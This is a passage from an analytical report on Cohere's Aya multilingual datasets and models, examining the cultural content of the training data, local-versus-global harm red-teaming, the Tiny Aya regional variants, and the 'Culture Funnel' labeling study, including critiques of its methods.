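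Volunteers may also not have written much about values. Singh and colleagues print seven examples, and six are factual, including questions about nasi lemak (a Malay rice dish), the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia, and the number of nests in a pigeon tower in the Iranian town of Meybod. The seventh is an Arabic request for a poem of praise, which the volunteer answered with verses saying that it is ugly to praise kings. Seven examples are too few to characterize the dataset, but they show that a question can be specific to a place without calling for a value judgement.

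The project's test prompts have a related limitation. For 101 languages, the team translated 200 English prompts that people had selected because they made sense across cultures. These prompts are useful for comparing the quality of a model's Wolof and Finnish, but they leave out many questions on which Wolof and Finnish speakers might want different advice. The team also had people write 250 original prompts in each of seven languages, which are better suited to studying such differences.

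### Harm that only some communities recognize

Local knowledge also helps with *red-teaming*, in which people write prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and Ermis, 2024) presents what it describes as the first human-annotated set of such prompts in different languages that distinguishes global harm from local harm.

People almost anywhere would recognize a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous, and safety data translated from English would teach a model to refuse it in Hindi too. That data would hardly ever include a request for a playground rhyme built around a nickname that only people in one region know to be an insult to a minority. An annotator from elsewhere would see nothing wrong with such a request.

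Aakanksha and colleagues used their prompts to test whether training can reduce both kinds of harm at once. They report state-of-the-art results across six languages with minimal loss of general performance. Of all the Aya research, this work is the most closely related to values, because what counts as an insult depends partly on a community's norms. The task still depends heavily on knowledge, since a model must have learned what the nickname means before it can treat it as offensive.

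The idea of local harm also requires someone to decide what a community considers harmful. In some countries the law forbids insulting the king, and many people there support the law while others consider it an abuse. Annotators from the same country could therefore disagree about whether a prompt asking for a satirical poem about him is harmful or legitimate political speech. Liang and colleagues faced the same problem when they told GPT-4 to remove whatever was offensive "in Arabic contexts" without naming a country.

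### Tiny Aya and its regional variants

Cohere trained later Aya models partly on *synthetic data*, which is text that a "teacher" model generates for another model to learn from. *Aya Expanse* (2024) describes this approach for versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Cohere has also worked on preference data, and Dang and colleagues used preference training on the earlier Aya 23. Synthetic data takes far less human effort than a year of volunteer work, but a model trained on it can pick up the teacher's stances, as Llama did from GPT-3.5's neutral answers in WildChat.

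*Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan et al., 2026) introduced a much smaller model, with 3.35 billion parameters, trained on 70 languages. The team released the base model, a version called Global that was fine-tuned for all languages, and three versions with later training aimed at particular regions. Of these, Cohere describes Earth as strongest in the languages of Africa and West Asia, Fire in those of South Asia, and Water in those of Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Several people who worked on Tiny Aya had also developed the method of rewriting translated prompts to suit a local setting.

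According to BetaKit's *From Amharic to Zulu*, Cohere said that regional training gives each model "stronger linguistic grounding and cultural nuance". That may be true, but the regions are culturally very broad. Earth is meant for people from Nigeria to Iran, and the Korean student in Athens would use Water for both languages, even though Korea and Greece have quite different expectations of daughters.

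The regional versions would still make a good experiment on values. They share a base model, so if Fire and Water gave different advice in the same language about an ageing mother, later training would be the likely reason. Salamanca and colleagues instead emphasize translation, understanding and the quality of generated text.

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares Tiny Aya with other models of up to 9 billion parameters and finds that its language ability is strongly skewed towards the languages with the most data. It underperforms in those with little or a moderate amount. In Standard Arabic, its base model scored 94.9%, within a point of the best of 23 base models, some of them much larger. In Amharic, it scored 92.0%, seven points behind the best.

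Users outside Cohere have found problems that testing one language at a time would miss. In a July summary of projects built with Tiny Aya, Cohere (2026) reports that the model's safety behaviour "shifts dramatically" when a prompt mixes languages. Many people in India and Nigeria mix languages in ordinary conversation, so cross-lingual consistency matters to them even within a single sentence. Community work on new data also continues, including AfriAya, which covers 13 African languages.

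### How much training data concerns culture

A dataset made by people around the world should contain more about their cultures than one made from English exercises or maths problems. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, tried to measure the cultural content of the data used at every stage of training. They used Command A, one of Cohere's language models, to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets by subject, task type, cultural content and the place the content concerns. The table shows the results for seven of the datasets.

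| Dataset | Use | Items labeled | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 1,510,000 | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Fine-tuning for reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Supervised fine-tuning | 134,000 | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preference training | 8,010 | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | None (users' conversations) | 2,910,000 | 23.9% |

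CulturaX is a filtered multilingual web corpus, and Dolci is the instruction data for OLMo 3. Sahu and colleagues call the drop from the first row to the fourth a "culture funnel". They argue that developers can't bring out cultural knowledge with clever prompts if later training has given the model little chance to learn or retain it.

The decline isn't as steady as they suggest. They write that alignment data contains even less cultural data than fine-tuning data. That is true of the number of items, about 11,000 in UltraFeedback (alignment) and 182,000 in Dolci (fine-tuning), but the cultural share of UltraFeedback is about 1.5 times that of Dolci.

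The reason is that 42% of the labeled Dolci items are about maths, compared with 4% in UltraFeedback. Excluding maths, the cultural share is about 18% in Dolci and 19% in UltraFeedback. Maths also makes up 89% of OpenThoughts. A large part of the funnel therefore reflects how much maths developers include, since adding maths problems lowers the percentage of cultural content without removing any of it. Whether the added maths does harm depends on how much a model forgets while training on it, which Sahu and colleagues didn't measure.

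The drop from pretraining to fine-tuning is also partly due to how the data was labeled. The researchers labeled whole documents in CulturaX but only the user's side of the later datasets, assuming that a cultural question will get a cultural answer. A long document has many more chances to mention something cultural than a short prompt. Suppose a prompt has 100 words, a document has 1,000, and each 100-word passage has an independent 10% chance of containing a cultural reference. Then 10% of prompts and 65% of documents would count as cultural, even though both have the same density of cultural references. These percentages are hypothetical but close to the real ones for Dolci and CulturaX. Length probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the labeling model may ignore a passing mention, but the shares are not directly comparable.

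The samples differ too. Sahu and colleagues took 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and 10,000 from each of the other languages, so only about 12% of the CulturaX sample is English. They tried to leave code and tool use out of the Dolci sample. If none of the unlabeled items were cultural, Dolci's share of cultural content would fall to about 8%, and the gap would widen.

Comparing Dolci with ShareLM avoids the problem of document length because the researchers labeled only what users wrote in both datasets. Users bring up culture in almost a quarter of ShareLM's chatbot conversations, about twice the share in Dolci. Developers who want instruction data to resemble real use therefore have some reason to include more cultural content.

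### What the labels count as culture

Command A assigned cultural content one of several labels. *Knowledge* covers facts and traditions, such as what people eat at a festival. *Preference* covers shared moral, social or political attitudes. *Dynamics* covers behaviour in a particular situation, such as choosing a gift for a wedding in Egypt, and *bias* covers stereotypes. *General culture* covers any other content with a cultural element, such as the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees.

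Of these, only preference directly concerns values in this report's sense, although a question about behaviour can involve them. Knowledge and general culture were the most common labels in every dataset. The 65% for CulturaX and the 68% for the Aya Dataset therefore do not measure how much of the text would teach a model people's views on subjects such as divorce.

Translation requests inflate the figures further. The instructions to Command A gave a request to translate a book passage from Russian to Korean as an example of general culture, whatever the passage was about, so the model labeled 95% of translation requests as cultural. These requests make up about 28% of the cultural items in Dolci, UltraFeedback, OpenThoughts and ShareLM combined.

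To check the labels, three native speakers in each of seven languages or written varieties classified 100 prompts from the Aya Dataset. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which CARE's annotators had scored between 0.84 and 0.92. On culture, agreement among the speakers ranged from only 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Command A's agreement with their majority label ranged from 0.11 in Traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi, and was 0.27 in English. Agreement on places was much higher, mostly above 0.8.

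Sahu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the ambiguity of culture, since people disagree about as much as the model does. That is a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't justify the measure. If three Egyptians can't agree whether a prompt concerns attitudes or customs, the share of prompts about attitudes isn't well defined. Agreement may be better on whether a prompt is cultural at all, and the difference between OpenThoughts and the Aya Dataset is large enough that it would remain despite many labelling errors.

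Command A also labeled prompts from four existing benchmarks, each designed around one aspect of culture. It gave the expected label to every prompt from NormAd, which tests etiquette, but to only 71% of those from CIVICS, which is about values. It labeled another 20% of the CIVICS prompts as knowledge. Its instructions included examples from all four benchmarks, so it probably does worse on unfamiliar material.

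### More languages and more places

Sahu and colleagues then added each dataset's languages one at a time, starting with English and then going from largest to smallest. The cultural share of the data soon stopped rising, but the number of places mentioned kept growing. Adding Amharic text to a corpus may not raise its cultural share, but it does add mentions of Ethiopia, which accounts for 73% of the Amharic cultural items linked to a place.

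They warn that translation alone doesn't have this effect. Translating a maths dataset into Amharic, for example, adds a language but no new places. Language identification also adds some noise, since the software found 109 languages in the Aya Dataset, which has 65.

Text in a widely spoken language covers some of the countries where it is spoken more than others. In the CulturaX sample, Spain accounts for 32% of the located cultural items in Spanish and Mexico for 13%, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. Brazil accounts for 74% of those in Portuguese and Portugal for 11%. The largest shares in Arabic are from Egypt (19%), Saudi Arabia (11%) and Morocco (6%). A model that learned its values from such text might match the values of Spaniards better than those of Mexicans, and a study that averaged over Spanish speakers would miss the difference.

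Cultural content in English is less dominated by one country than one might expect. The United States accounts for 18% of the located cultural items in English, followed by India with 8% and the United Kingdom with 4%. Nayeem and Rafiei found that the wording of English corpora was mostly American, but an article with American spelling can be about another country's culture, such as a wedding in Kerala.

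India was the most common location in both CulturaX and Dolci. The sampling may partly explain this in CulturaX, because India has many languages and the researchers took the same number of documents from each.

### Two attempts to train on cultural data

In the last part of the study, Sahu and colleagues tested whether their labels could improve a model. They translated about 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into Tiny Aya's 66 other languages, which gave them 3.1 million examples.

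In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global further on only the 15% of these examples that were labeled as cultural. In the second, they fine-tuned the base model on all 3.1 million examples, once without labels and once with the labels inserted as markers between the prompt and the answer. For a question about taking pastries to a friend in Zimbabwe, the markers would give the topic as social behaviour and the country as Zimbabwe. The researchers removed many of the markers at random so that the model would learn to supply them itself.

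The table gives the percentage of correct answers. NormAd tests whether a model can judge if someone's behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a given country, BLEnD tests everyday cultural knowledge, and BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes.

| Training | NormAd | BLEnD | Maths | General knowledge | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 70.8 | 32.8 | 60.1 | 53.5 | 67.0 |
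| Global, then cultural examples | 71.0 | 32.0 | 55.1 | 51.9 | 67.0 |
| Base model, all examples | 65.4 | 30.0 | 55.1 | 44.9 | 41.3 |
| Base model, all examples with markers | 73.4 | 29.0 | 55.1 | 47.2 | 47.3 |

Training on the cultural examples alone raised the NormAd score by only 0.2 points, and it lowered BLEnD by 0.8 and maths by five. The markers helped more, raising NormAd by 8.0 points and BBQ by 6.0, although they lowered BLEnD by 1.0.

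The gain on NormAd disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. The model trained without markers scored 68.6, and the one trained with them scored 64.7. Perhaps a model that first names the country and the kind of question has already done some of the reasoning, so the markers help only a model that would otherwise answer immediately. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less may be chance.

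The failure of the cultural examples is weak evidence about native data, because all the training prompts were translated from English. A filter can select the prompts in an English dataset that mention festivals, but these will only cover festivals that English-speaking users asked about. The researchers note that other teams had more success with data collected specifically for its cultural content.

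### From cultural content to values

The Aya Dataset's 68% is good evidence that people produce material developers would otherwise lack when they write in their own language and are encouraged to write about their own region. It isn't evidence that this material changes a model's stance on anything. When Chen and colleagues compared Aya's examples with translated ones, they tested knowledge, ability and the quality of answers, not values. NormAd comes closer to testing values, but a model can know that a gesture is rude in Thailand without giving a Thai user different advice.

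Cohere's researchers have also done much of the evaluation themselves. The company's lab organized the volunteers, built the Aya models, and ran the study that gave its own dataset the highest cultural share in the table. Cohere's model assigned the labels, and its in-house annotators checked them. Three of the researchers, Daniel D'souza, Julia Kreutzer and Marzieh Fadaee, worked on both the Aya Dataset and *The Culture Funnel*. The high share is believable because the volunteers had been asked for this kind of material, but much depends on the lab's own definitions, such as its decision to count translation requests as cultural.

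Other researchers can test this because Cohere has released both the Aya Dataset and the labels. They could fine-tune one copy of a base model on Aya's Hindi examples and another on the same number of examples translated from English, then compare both models' stances with those of surveyed Hindi speakers. They would first have to count how many of the Hindi examples concern attitudes. If nearly all of them are about dishes, poets and festivals, the two models might well give the same advice about the father's shop.
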